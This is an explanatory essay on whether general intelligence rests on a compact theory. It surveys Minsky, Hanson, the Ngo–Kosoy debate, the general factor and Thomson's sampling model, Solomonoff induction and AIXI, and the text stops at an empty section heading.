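# Does general intelligence have a compact theory?

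## What would a compact theory of intelligence be a theory of?

General intelligence is the ability of a person, animal or machine to achieve goals across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about what underlies it. Some expect a few simple principles, like those physicists found for motion and electricity. Others expect a large collection of special-purpose solutions with little in common. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) calls the matter in dispute the *intelligibility of intelligence*, meaning the degree to which efficient general intelligence follows from simple general principles rather than from many special-case solutions.

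Salamon and colleagues framed the dispute with two older views. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once guessed that building human-level AI would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. Salamon and colleagues read this as the hope for a theory comparable to special relativity, which engineers could then apply. They contrasted it with the work of the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby. *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) likened the human mind to a Swiss army knife, which copes with many situations because it has many components, each designed for a different problem. If machine intelligence is like that too, AI will advance by accumulating techniques, one domain at a time. Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence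 available in 2010 modestly favored McCarthy's view.

McCarthy's writings are less one-sided than the quip. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and said it involves a number of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) wished for a "general theory of special tricks". He thus accepted the other side's view that intelligence involves special tricks, but hoped for a theory of them. He also accepted that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without providing the understanding he wanted from AI research.

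Cosmides and Tooby argued against the view that the mind consists of a few general-purpose mechanisms, such as "learning" or "reasoning", that work the same way on any subject. They gave several reasons why such a mind could not have evolved. Success means different things in different problems, such as choosing food and choosing a mate, so a general mechanism has no single standard to aim at. A more general system also has vastly more possibilities to consider. And individuals cannot learn some useful facts from their own experience. A woman cannot work out this way which plant toxins harm an embryo, but natural selection, acting over thousands of generations, can produce the food aversions of early pregnancy.

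Cosmides and Tooby also had experimental evidence from the Wason selection task, which asks people which cases they must check to find out whether an "if-then" rule has been broken. Fewer than 10% of subjects choose correctly when the rule is an ordinary one, such as "if a person is a Leo, then that person is brave". Cosmides and Tooby found that 70 to 90% do when breaking the rule means cheating in an exchange, as with a rule that only people with a tattooed face may eat cassava root. Since the two problems have the same logical form, this is good evidence that human reasoning depends on its subject matter. It is weaker evidence about intelligence as such, because the human mind is only one example of it.

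The claim that general methods are too weak to work has held up less well. In 1994 AI programs struggled to recognise a drinks can. Engineers have since applied much the same learning method successfully to images, speech, text and protein sequences. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this success partly to statistical patterns that these kinds of data share. A general method of this kind could still produce a set of specialised tools, like a Swiss army knife.

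### Algorithms, heuristics and neural networks

An *algorithm* is a finite list of explicit steps for solving a problem. Long multiplication is an algorithm that gives the right answer for any two whole numbers. A *heuristic* is a rule that gives a right or nearly right answer for some class of inputs, but not in general. Rounding each number to its leading digit is a heuristic for multiplication. It turns 198 × 51 into 200 × 50, and the result, 10,000, is within one percent of the true answer, 10,098. The same rule turns 14 × 14 into 10 × 10, which gives about half of the true answer, 196. Someone who expects a compact theory of intelligence expects intelligence to rest on a general algorithm, something like long multiplication. Someone with the opposing view expects a *bag of heuristics*, many narrow rules whose results combine to produce the output, with no general algorithm behind them.

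The leading AI systems are *neural networks*. A neural network is a mathematical function, assembled from many simple operations, that turns input numbers (an encoded sentence or picture) into output numbers. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, adjustable numbers of which a large network has billions. Nobody sets these by hand. Engineers start from random values and apply a *learning rule*, a short procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. The usual choice is a form of gradient descent:

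θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights at step t, and L is the error on the training examples. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. The learning rate η controls the size of the move. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

### What "compact" means

A *compact theory* of a behaviour or system is a set of principles that is far shorter than the behaviour or system itself, but from which one can derive its important features. Computer scientists can measure length here using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

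Consider a million binary digits that alternate, 010101 and so on. The program "print 01 half a million times" produces all of them, so their complexity is tiny. Now consider a million digits that someone obtained by tossing a coin. Almost certainly no program does much better than "print", followed by the million digits themselves. A counting argument shows why. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter than n, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by more than ten digits. (The choice of programming language shifts these lengths only by a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to another.)

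McCarthy mentions that proving a given program is the shortest, or close to it, is unsolvable in general. So although a believer can settle the dispute by producing a short description of intelligence, a sceptic has no comparable way to prove that none exists, and must argue from failed searches and indirect evidence.

But Kolmogorov complexity concerns exact reproduction, and a theory may leave things out. No short program reproduces the million coin tosses, but the description "a fair coin, tossed a million times" still implies a good deal about them, for example that the share of ones will fall within a tenth of a percentage point of one half about 95 times in 100. So whether something has a compact theory depends on which of its features matter. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks when they note that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big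 as the world and of little use.

### Four things a theory could describe

Much of the disagreement about a theory of intelligence comes from people having different objects in mind. There are at least four.

A theory of *ideal reasoning* describes how a reasoner with unlimited time and memory should learn and decide. The best-known example is the universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. The method considers every program that could be generating the observations and gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra binary digit of length. It then discards the programs that contradict the observations and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. Given unlimited computing power and ever more data, such a method predicts at least as well as any computable predictor. Salamon and colleagues note that such algorithms fit easily in 100 lines of Python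 code.

A compact theory could also describe the *learning process*, meaning how a network changes during training. Simon and colleagues list its ingredients as the architecture (how the network's operations connect), the data, the task and the learning rule. Researchers can inspect all of these and record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues write that the obstacle is "complexity" and not "opacity", because the ingredients interact in very many dimensions. They expect a "learning mechanics" that predicts coarse statistics of training, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. A small part of this theory already exists. If an engineer doubles both the learning rate and the number of examples used per step, and takes half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. Theorists have derived this rule by treating training as a continuous process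 with random noise.

A theory of intelligence could also be a theory of the *trained network*, explaining what one finished set of weights computes. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to do this by identifying a network's internal parts and how they interact. Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology and their own to physics. Results in interpretability so far mostly explain individual behaviors. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. Researchers have worked out how a small network does addition. They have also traced a familiar mistake, the answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to networks treating the numbers as dates. A compact theory of a whole network would have to explain most of its abilities in far less space than the weights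 occupy.

Finally, a theory might describe the *structure of the world being learned*. Under Zipf's law, for example, the second most common word in a long text appears roughly half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, across many languages. Such regularities matter because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats the others across all possible worlds. Salamon and colleagues conclude that if one general intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share a "general intelligibility" that it can exploit.

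Finding a compact theory of one of these objects does not show whether the others have one. Solomonoff's ideal learner needs unlimited computing power, so its existence does not show whether any efficient general learner exists, let alone a simple one. His mathematics would still be correct if every practical mind were a collection of tricks. Similarly, Zipf's law is true of a text whether the network trained on it has found a short algorithm or memorised a long table of cases.

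Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, think that natural selection has a compact theory but the mind it produced does not. Natural selection has a short description: designs that solve recurring problems of survival and reproduction better than their rivals spread through a population. From this they infer that the mind is a "heterogeneous collection" of abilities. They think each ability has its own theory, which states what problem it solves and why, but that no single theory covers them all. Neural networks could turn out the same way, since a learning rule that fits on one line produces billions of weights. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, another supplement to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, grants that there may be no complete and short description of how a large language model (a network trained on text, like the one behind ChatGPT) works, because the machinery behind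 one behaviour might be in a thousand different places.

We can also understand a particular system without having a theory of intelligence. Programmers wrote the chess program Deep Blue by hand and can explain every part of it. But a full account of Deep Blue explains little beyond chess. McCarthy complained that chess programs use enormous amounts of computation to make up for missing intellectual mechanisms.

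### Existing, being graspable and making predictions

Even if we agree on what the theory is about, "intelligence has a theory" can mean that a compact theory exists, that people could grasp it, or that it would predict what a particular system does.

A compact theory of intelligence might exist without people being able to understand it. For a network with a trillion weights of two bytes each, a theory a thousand times shorter than the network would be compact by most standards but would still fill about a million printed pages. The principles could also be short but too strange for human minds. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* raises this worry, and one of its replies is that people have often wrongly declared things, such as life, to be beyond understanding. Its main ground for confidence is the progress already made, such as exact mathematical accounts of what makes one hypothesis simpler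 than another. Both are reasons for optimism about intelligence in general, but they are weaker reasons to expect that a given network has a description anyone could read.

Explaining something is different from predicting its details, as the same essay illustrates with fire. Chemists know what fire is, why it happens and how to control it, but they can't predict which fragment of a burning log will become the first ember to float west. A theory of intelligence could likewise be correct and useful without predicting whether a particular network will give a particular answer. Good predictions also don't always require a formal theory. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* points out that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain, although she could not write down how she does it.

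People worried about the risks of AI care about the answer because some plans for building very capable AI safely require first finding a theory that people can understand and that covers the system they intend to build. The danger does not depend on whether such a theory exists, since a machine that nobody could ever understand might still be able to kill us.

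## Why expect intelligence to be lawful, or messy, before looking inside a network?

People argued about whether intelligence has a compact theory long before they had large networks to inspect. They drew their evidence from psychology, the history of technology, the evolution of brains and the record of other sciences.

### Many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, became a sceptic partly through trying to build a robot. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) recounts that in the late 1960s, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted a machine that would look at a structure of children's building blocks through a camera and copy it with a mechanical hand. This took several years and hundreds of small programs, including Move, See and Grasp. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, so it also had to use knowledge about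 which objects it was likely to see. Minsky and Papert found no single method that worked well by itself.

Minsky turned this experience into a theory of the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as a society of *agents*, parts simple enough to understand, none of which is intelligent by itself. A common kind of agent, the *K-line*, does nothing except switch on a particular set of other agents. After someone solves a problem, a K-line can store the set that was active and switch it on again when a similar problem comes up. K-lines also serve as concepts. The meaning of "apple" is spread across separate groups of agents for colour, shape and taste, and others that deal with what apples cost and where to find them, and the K-line for "apple" switches on the right states in each.

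In section 30.8 of the book, *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky asks what magical trick makes people intelligent, and answers that "there is no trick". He thought people can go a whole life without putting a fork in an eye because they have many imperfect methods, and when one fails another takes over. Similarly, he thought animals eat and reproduce because they have a collection of mechanisms that each help in some situations, not because they have a survival instinct.

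In *Evolution intervened between psychology and physics*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011, Minsky said he didn't expect psychology to resemble physics. Evolution built the brain through a long series of accidents, he said, so he expected "7,000 principles" rather than seven. In *The strange history of neuroscience*, also from Web of Stories, he pointed to the index of a neurology textbook, which lists perhaps 200 or more parts of the brain with different functions. Elsewhere in the Web of Stories interviews, he recalled that the psychologist Clark Hull looked for Newton-like laws of behaviour and had about 120 by the time he gave up.

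Some of Minsky's friends in neuroscience told him not to worry about the textbook index, because all areas of the brain have almost the same structure and differ mainly in their location and connections. In people blind from birth, for example, areas that normally process sight come to process sound and touch. Minsky replied that people are almost the same too, since they are all between four and eight feet tall, and that the differences are what matter. Both sides can be right, because if similar tissue learns different jobs, the brain's learning process may have a compact theory even though an adult brain contains hundreds of different mechanisms. The robot is weaker evidence now that trained networks recognise objects in images. These networks may still combine many separate cues, but programmers don't have to supply them.

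The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view by thinking about tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that most of the value in what students learn, or in what firms know how to do, comes from many specific tools rather than the few most general ones. Innovation has the same pattern. The biggest jumps in the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives made up a small fraction of the total gain from about 1800 on. Citations of academic papers follow the same distribution in every field, including mathematics, which people tend to picture as a few powerful results. Hanson saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He suspected that people who disagree are thinking of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, and assuming he must have been better at five core things rather than 100,000 small ones.

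But locomotives do have a compact theory. No engine that takes heat from a source at temperature T₁ and releases it into surroundings at temperature T₂ can turn more than a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. With steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is one third. The formula holds for every steam engine, whatever its valves and pistons. Engineers had been building steam engines for over a century when Sadi Carnot published the principle behind it in 1824. So a technology can advance by many small steps and still have a compact theory. But nobody can design a valve from Carnot's principle, and most of the improvements Hanson counts could not be derived from it either.

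Hanson also thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and said he would change his view if big innovations greatly improved a system's performance. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, and general-purpose language models have replaced many specialised programs. This is evidence against his view of how people would build AI, but weaker evidence against his view of what intelligence consists of, because one training method could fill a network with thousands of small tools. Hanson made a similar point in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go from little more than the rules. He called the program one more simple general tool, and said the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both broad and capable.

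### Momentum or fitness?

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo named the opposing outlook "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate that followed, quotes his description of it as a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is also essential to biology, but biologists have no simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its more basic traits. Ngo thinks no such equation exists, because fitness depends on practically everything about the organism and its environment, as when thick fur helps an animal in Norway but would harm it in the Sahara.

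Ngo took messiness as the default, without claiming to prove it, because most things have no neat formal theory and the examples of intelligence we have (humans, animals and neural networks) all look messy. Ngo granted that people's success at tasks they did not evolve for is some evidence for a compact theory. But animals can also thrive in places they did not evolve for, as rabbits did in Australia, and we don't conclude from this that fitness has a simple formula.

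The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that there is still a mathematical theory of evolution. Biologists can define fitness as the expected number of descendants and work out a lot without knowing where it comes from. Suppose that 1% of a population of bacteria carries a gene variant that gives them 1% more descendants per generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For carriers to make up 99% of the population, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase that takes about 920 generations. The calculation is the same whether the variant helps the bacteria digest sugar or resist a virus.

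Ngo answered that such a theory doesn't help anyone build a better bird. We might learn from a comparable theory of intelligence that agents do worse when other agents oppose them and better when they have more computing power, which is true but not very useful. Kosoy thought birds were a misleading example because they already exist and nobody designed them. Mechanics and thermodynamics help a lot when someone wants to build a car from scratch, especially in making sure it doesn't explode.

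Evolution corresponds to the learning process and the bird to the trained network, two of the four things a theory of intelligence could describe. Ngo and Kosoy more or less agree that birds are messy, but disagree about whether building AI is more like breeding birds or designing cars. At present it is more like breeding birds, since engineers choose a training procedure but do not design the network it produces. Kosoy hopes a theory would let them design the network too.

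In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement as mainly about how much we can learn about the AI systems we are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining what happens at extreme speeds, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children. He thought that "perfect fitness" does not make sense. We can call one person more intelligent than another without supposing that perfect intelligence exists. Ngo would rather start from how intelligence functions in real systems, much as physicists worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew about electrons.

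Abram Demski, who was working on theories of ideal reasoning, partly agreed. He thought that rationality probably is more like fitness than like momentum, but that biologists were still right to want a theory of evolution. He also saw the ideal reasoner as a starting point, from which researchers go on to ask how a reasoner with limited computing power should behave. So Ngo's objection is strongest against theories that describe only the ideal reasoner. It is weaker against theories that go on to cover limited reasoners, unless the ideal is incoherent, as Ngo suspects. Whether real systems come closer to the ideal as they improve is a separate, empirical question.

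Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, cared more about precision. As *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs his argument, it is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build something two or more levels above it. Transistor physics is exact enough for engineers to build logic gates on it, processors on the gates, and programs on the processors without small errors piling up. Shah expected theories of rationality to stay too imprecise for this. If he was right, a theory of intelligence could be compact and true, like the theory of natural selection, but still too imprecise for engineers to derive a working system from it.

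### Why some sciences are cleaner than others

Kosoy also had a positive argument, which starts from a ranking of the sciences. Mathematics and fundamental physics are the cleanest, and chemistry, biology, psychology and economics get steadily messier. Kosoy's explanation is that the later sciences zoom in on particular parts of the world, and a theory has to specify where to zoom. A general theory of planets can be short, but a description of the Earth has to include whatever makes it different from other planets, and a description of Africa's coastline needs more detail still. We should therefore expect a simple theory of fundamental physics but no simple equation for Africa's coastline.

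Kosoy argues that the general theory of rationality belongs at the clean end, even before physics, because it covers how to form correct beliefs about anything, including physics. Particular minds belong much further toward the messy end, because their hardware, goals, surroundings and accidental design flaws all add detail. On this account, we should expect human brains to be messy, and their messiness does not count against a simple theory of minds in general.

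Kosoy supports this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler theories. The razor helps us choose among theories that fit the evidence equally well, but it doesn't guarantee that every subject has a simple theory. Ngo replied that a tool can be more complicated than the thing we use it to understand. Mathematics, for example, is far more complex than noughts and crosses, but it lets us analyse the game completely. Similarly, physics could be simple even if the ability to discover it is not.

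A problem with a short definition may also have no short *efficient* solution. Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers, is an example. For grids with two rows and two columns, the school method needs eight multiplications and four additions, and its rule fits on one line. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven multiplications, but it is much stranger and uses 18 additions and subtractions. If a computer applies it repeatedly to grids with n rows and n columns, the work grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³. Later methods reduce the exponent to about 2.4 but are far more complicated. If intelligence is like this, more capable minds will need longer descriptions.

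Kosoy replied that the simple method is good enough for most purposes. Even if intelligence turned out to need a long series of ever more complicated algorithms, Kosoy argued, there should still be a theory that defines intelligence and predicts how it depends on program length and computing time. That would be a real theory, but one of ideal reasoning under limits. Every capable mind could still be a long list of tricks, which is most of what Minsky and Hanson meant.

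### Handaxes, reactors and burning logs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more confident. One of the four reasons they give in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* is that people once made the mistake of declaring life beyond understanding. As late as 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Kelvin was wrong, but biologists explained life with cells, genes and many thousands of proteins, each with its own function, rather than with a few equations. The history of biology is a reason to think that people can understand intelligence, but it gives little reason to expect a short explanation.

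Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from studies of people with amnesia, some of whom repeat the same joke word for word. They infer that the person's brain is running a calculation that small changes in circumstances don't disturb, and that scientists could in principle trace it from, say, seeing a nurse, to wanting to amuse, to telling the joke. That seems right, but a bag of heuristics would also produce this repetition. A stored rule like "when a nurse comes in, tell the sailboat joke" gives the same joke every morning.

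Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from generality is harder to answer. Bees have brains specialised for building hives, and they can't build dams. If humans had a separate brain area for each thing they make, nobody could have built a nuclear reactor until evolution had produced an area for it. But more or less the same genes that gave our ancestors brains for chipping handaxes gave their descendants brains that invented farming, guns and reactors. Natural selection can't have prepared anyone for reactors, so they conclude that there must be an underlying pattern that the genes were able to exploit again and again.

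An ordinary computer seems to be a counterexample, a general system without such a pattern. The same hardware plays chess, forecasts the weather and keeps accounts, and its basic design is fairly simple. Salamon and colleagues count this simplicity as mild evidence for the intelligibility of intelligence. But the shared hardware doesn't mean that chess and accounting share a principle, because programmers wrote a separate program for each. Nobody programs a brain. Whatever produces its programs is general, so the argument from generality works best as an argument for a compact theory of learning, and is much weaker evidence about what a person ends up with after learning.

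Sceptics can also explain generality by combination. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that networking specialists together could make a good generalist. If each task needs five tools, just 20 narrow tools give 15,504 possible sets, so a mind with a few hundred tools could cope with a great many tasks it did not evolve for. But something has to choose the right tools for a new task and put them together in the right order. Minsky's K-lines can bring back combinations that worked before, but no one had a stored combination for the first reactor. The search for new combinations is either a general method or another collection of tricks, and we can't tell which from the reactor example.

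Hanson would add that no single brain invented the reactor. In the AI Impacts interview, he says that a human who grew up without culture would not be much better than a chimpanzee, and that the decisive change was the ability to accumulate innovations across generations. That ability may have needed only modest improvements in observing and imitating others and in controlling the hands and voice. Culture itself looks like a mixture of general and specialized inventions. Salamon and colleagues note that people became more effective through a few general ones, such as the scientific method, and many specialized ones, such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals.

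So culture explains part of what Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the brain. But every child can learn whatever the local culture teaches, from tracking antelope to differential equations, so the brain must be general in some sense. And if a few modest changes turned an ape brain into one that can support all of culture, that also suggests evolution didn't have to add many new mechanisms.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence has to be messy in order to work just because ChatGPT may have no short description. They compare the messiness of actual minds to that of burning logs. An ancient philosopher who saw that no two logs burn alike might have wrongly concluded that nobody would ever understand fire.

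The comparison with fire is partly fair, since a simple process can underlie disordered details. But we know which details of fire to ignore because we understand its chemistry, and we have no equivalent understanding of intelligence. If a mind's capability depends on how its thousands of parts are arranged, a theory that ignored the arrangement might describe the properties of the parts but would not explain the capability.

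### Bigger brains and clever octopuses

Animal brains offer a more direct test. If intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to produce a smarter animal by adding more copies of structures it already has, much as adding more circuits of the same design makes a parallel computer faster. If intelligence is instead a list of special cases, simple mutations should not help much. Salamon and colleagues compare this second possibility to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the numbers in the second half.

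The cited evidence favours simple principles. Brain size correlates with measures of intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. In non-human primates, overall brain size predicts cognitive ability better than brain size relative to the body, as we would expect if adding brain tissue were enough to increase ability.

But the phone book comparison assumes that genes must supply the contents of the brain. Genes might instead supply blank pages and a way of filling them in, while the animal collects the numbers during its life. A simple mutation that adds pages would then make the animal more capable, even though what it writes on them is still a list. So the correlation with brain size is evidence against evolution having had to design each ability separately, but not against a learned collection of tricks. The correlation among humans is also modest, which leaves plenty of room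 for differences in how brains are organised.

Complex learning also seems to have evolved several times. Salamon and colleagues list crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so most of what makes either clever must have evolved separately. Salamon and colleagues infer that complex learning is relatively easy to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system.

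There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, all these animals inherited nervous systems, and Salamon and colleagues cite a 1998 argument by Hanson that nervous systems may have needed an extremely unlikely coincidence to evolve. We could not easily tell from our own planet, because creatures able to ask the question exist only where the coincidence happened. Second, things that evolve easily need not have a common mechanism. Insects, birds and bats evolved wings separately, and their wings have little in common structurally, but they all rely on the physics of air, which has a compact theory. The clever animals might similarly share a kind of problem, and a theory of good solutions to it, while their brains solve it in different ways.

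Salamon and colleagues also mention evidence against intelligibility. Human brains are very good at old tasks, such as seeing and navigating, and surprisingly bad at new ones, such as doing long sums in the head. This would be expected if people handle new tasks by reusing old abilities, for instance by using mental images to think about abstract ideas. They conclude that specific abilities evolve more easily than general-purpose thinking, and that many different specific abilities can be used to approximate general intelligence. They call the evidence for intelligibility "extremely preliminary".

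### One factor or many abilities?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even on tests as different as vocabulary and mental rotation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a single *general factor*, now called *g*, that contributes to performance on every test. Statisticians measure such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people, which is somewhat under half in typical sets of tests. Similar analyses of AI models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) also find that one factor accounts for much of the variation between models. In both cases the factor may reflect a single underlying ability, but finding the factor doesn't establish that such an ability exists.

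The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that this does not follow. Suppose that people have just four abilities, A, B, C and D, which vary independently, so that a person's level of one tells you nothing about the others. Each ability varies between people by the same amount, with a variance of 1. There are four tests, and the score on each is the sum of three abilities:

| Test | Abilities it uses |
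|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D |
| 2 | A, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, D |
| 4 | A, B, C |

Each test adds up three independent abilities, so its variance is 3. Any two tests share two abilities, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 2/3. When every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first factor captures a share (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. For these four tests, that share is (1 + 3 × 2/3)/4, or 75%. A researcher who saw only the scores would report a very strong general factor, even though the four abilities are independent and none of them contributes to every test.

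In Spearman's explanation, each test depends on one general ability and one ability specific to that test. If the general ability accounts for two thirds of each test's variance and the specific ability accounts for the rest, the correlation between any two tests is again 2/3, so no analysis of the correlations could tell the two cases apart.

Thomson's model also works for larger numbers of abilities. If there are 1,000 and each test draws on 400 at random, two tests will share about 160, which gives a correlation of 160/400, or 0.4. With ten such tests, the first factor accounts for 46% of the variation, close to what psychologists find in people. The correlation roughly equals the fraction of all abilities that each test uses. If each test drew on only 20 of the 1,000, the correlation would be 0.02 and the general factor would practically disappear.

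The general factor is therefore a problem for the version of scepticism in which each task has its own few mechanisms and these vary independently. It is compatible with Hanson's view that the brain uses many modules for each task, and with Minsky's view that even simple problems involve many agents.

The general factor also describes how individuals differ, and the cause of those differences can be quite unlike the mechanisms that produce the abilities. Good health might improve all of a person's abilities at once, however many separate mechanisms produce them. Among AI models, large differences in size and training data are an obvious candidate for such a common cause, since extra training could improve thousands of unrelated heuristics together. Conversely, a general algorithm that everyone had to the same degree would not appear in the factor, because it would not contribute to differences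 in scores.

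## What do theorems say about simple and general predictors?

The arguments so far have relied on comparisons with engines, birds and brains, but there are also theorems about how simple a general learner can be. Most of them concern a predictor that is given the first digits of a binary sequence and must predict the next one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that we can restate any problem of learning from experience in this form. For example, forecasting the weather means continuing a record of past weather, and recognising handwriting means continuing a list of images and their labels.

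### A perfect predictor in one line

Solomonoff's method, which gives shorter programs more weight, rests on a single formula:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output starts with x

Here x is the digits seen so far and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in binary digits. The sum leaves out programs with superfluous digits at the end. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each digit and runs it on a general-purpose computer. The chance of tossing one particular program of 10 digits is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. M(x) is the chance that the random program's output starts with x. To predict the next digit, we compare M(x0) with M(x1) and choose the digit that gives the larger value.

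The formula gives more weight to simple programs, even though the coin makes all strings of a given length equally likely. A program of 10 digits works the same way whatever digits follow it. Of all the strings of 100 digits, 2^90 begin with that program, while only 2^50 begin with a given program of 50 digits. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification for Occam's razor, since a preference for simplicity follows from treating all strings equally.

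If a program of K digits generates the sequence, the method makes at most K wrong guesses, even if the sequence goes on forever. The program contributes at least 2^(−K) to M(x) however long x gets, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K). M(x) starts no higher than 1, and every wrong guess at least halves it, because the digit that turned up had at most half of the weight. More than K wrong guesses would therefore push M(x) below 2^(−K).

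The method also works for chance events, such as tosses of a biased coin. Its probabilities converge on the true ones, and the total expected squared error is at most about 0.7 times the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The method often does much better than this bound. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one picture that takes a million digits to describe. The bound allows about a million mistakes, but the method will make very few more after seeing the picture once.

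The choice of programming language affects these numbers. If a translator between two languages takes 1,000 digits, the guaranteed limit on mistakes can differ by 1,000. This makes no difference in the long run, but the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that it could matter in practice.

The formula is compact, but no computer can evaluate it. To compute M(x), we would have to know which programs eventually print x. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing x might still print it later, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can settle such questions. If we keep running more programs for longer, and add the weight of each one that prints x, the total rises towards M(x), but we never know how close it is.

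### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent called AIXI, which acts as well as predicts. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Its life ends after cycle m. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum gives a weight to each possible history of observations and rewards by adding up the weights of all the programs q that would produce it in response to the agent's actions. These programs are the agent's hypotheses about the world. The bracket adds up the agent's rewards from now until the end of its life. The alternating maxima and sums cover every possible future, with each maximum picking the best action and each sum averaging over the observations and rewards that might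 follow.

No agent collects more reward than AIXI when we average over all computable worlds using the same weights. Another agent may do better in a particular world. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a definition of intelligence, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent possible by definition.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grants that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy. But he sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour shouldn't have a simple description, since repeating z → z² + c produces endlessly intricate fractals. AIXI's formula has no terms for logic or creativity, but Hutter expects AIXI to develop both because they help it collect reward. He also says that most claims of this kind have yet to be proved.

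So we already have at least a good candidate for a compact theory of ideal reasoning. How much can we learn from it about reasoners that could exist? Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to the theory of perfect chess, which is also compact. A perfect player follows every line of play to the end of the game and chooses the move that leads to the best result it can force. There are more possible games than atoms in the universe, so no computer can do this. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by looking much less far ahead and using rules of thumb to judge the positions it reached. Its programmers knew from the theory what to approximate, but they couldn't get the rules of thumb from it.

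A computer could work out perfect chess in a finite time, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can even approximate AIXI, including one that revises its answer forever. One problem is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite computation can confirm the tie. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best doesn't need to detect ties, and Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate such an agent in the limit. They think an ideal that can't be approximated in this way would be useless for guiding practical research.

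Researchers have also built or designed versions that run in finite time, but these are slower or less general. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes an agent that does at least as well as any other agent with a program of up to l digits and t steps of computing time. It needs about t × 2^l steps, which is more than 10^30 times t for programs of only 100 digits. A practical approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It is fast because it considers only worlds in which the odds of the next observation depend on a limited stretch of recent history.

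Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which also doesn't supply designs, and add that theory of this kind has not been the main driver of modern AI. But thermodynamics is more useful in one respect, because engineers can compare their engine's efficiency with the maximum given by Carnot's formula, while nobody can compute AIXI's score.

### Why no short program can learn everything

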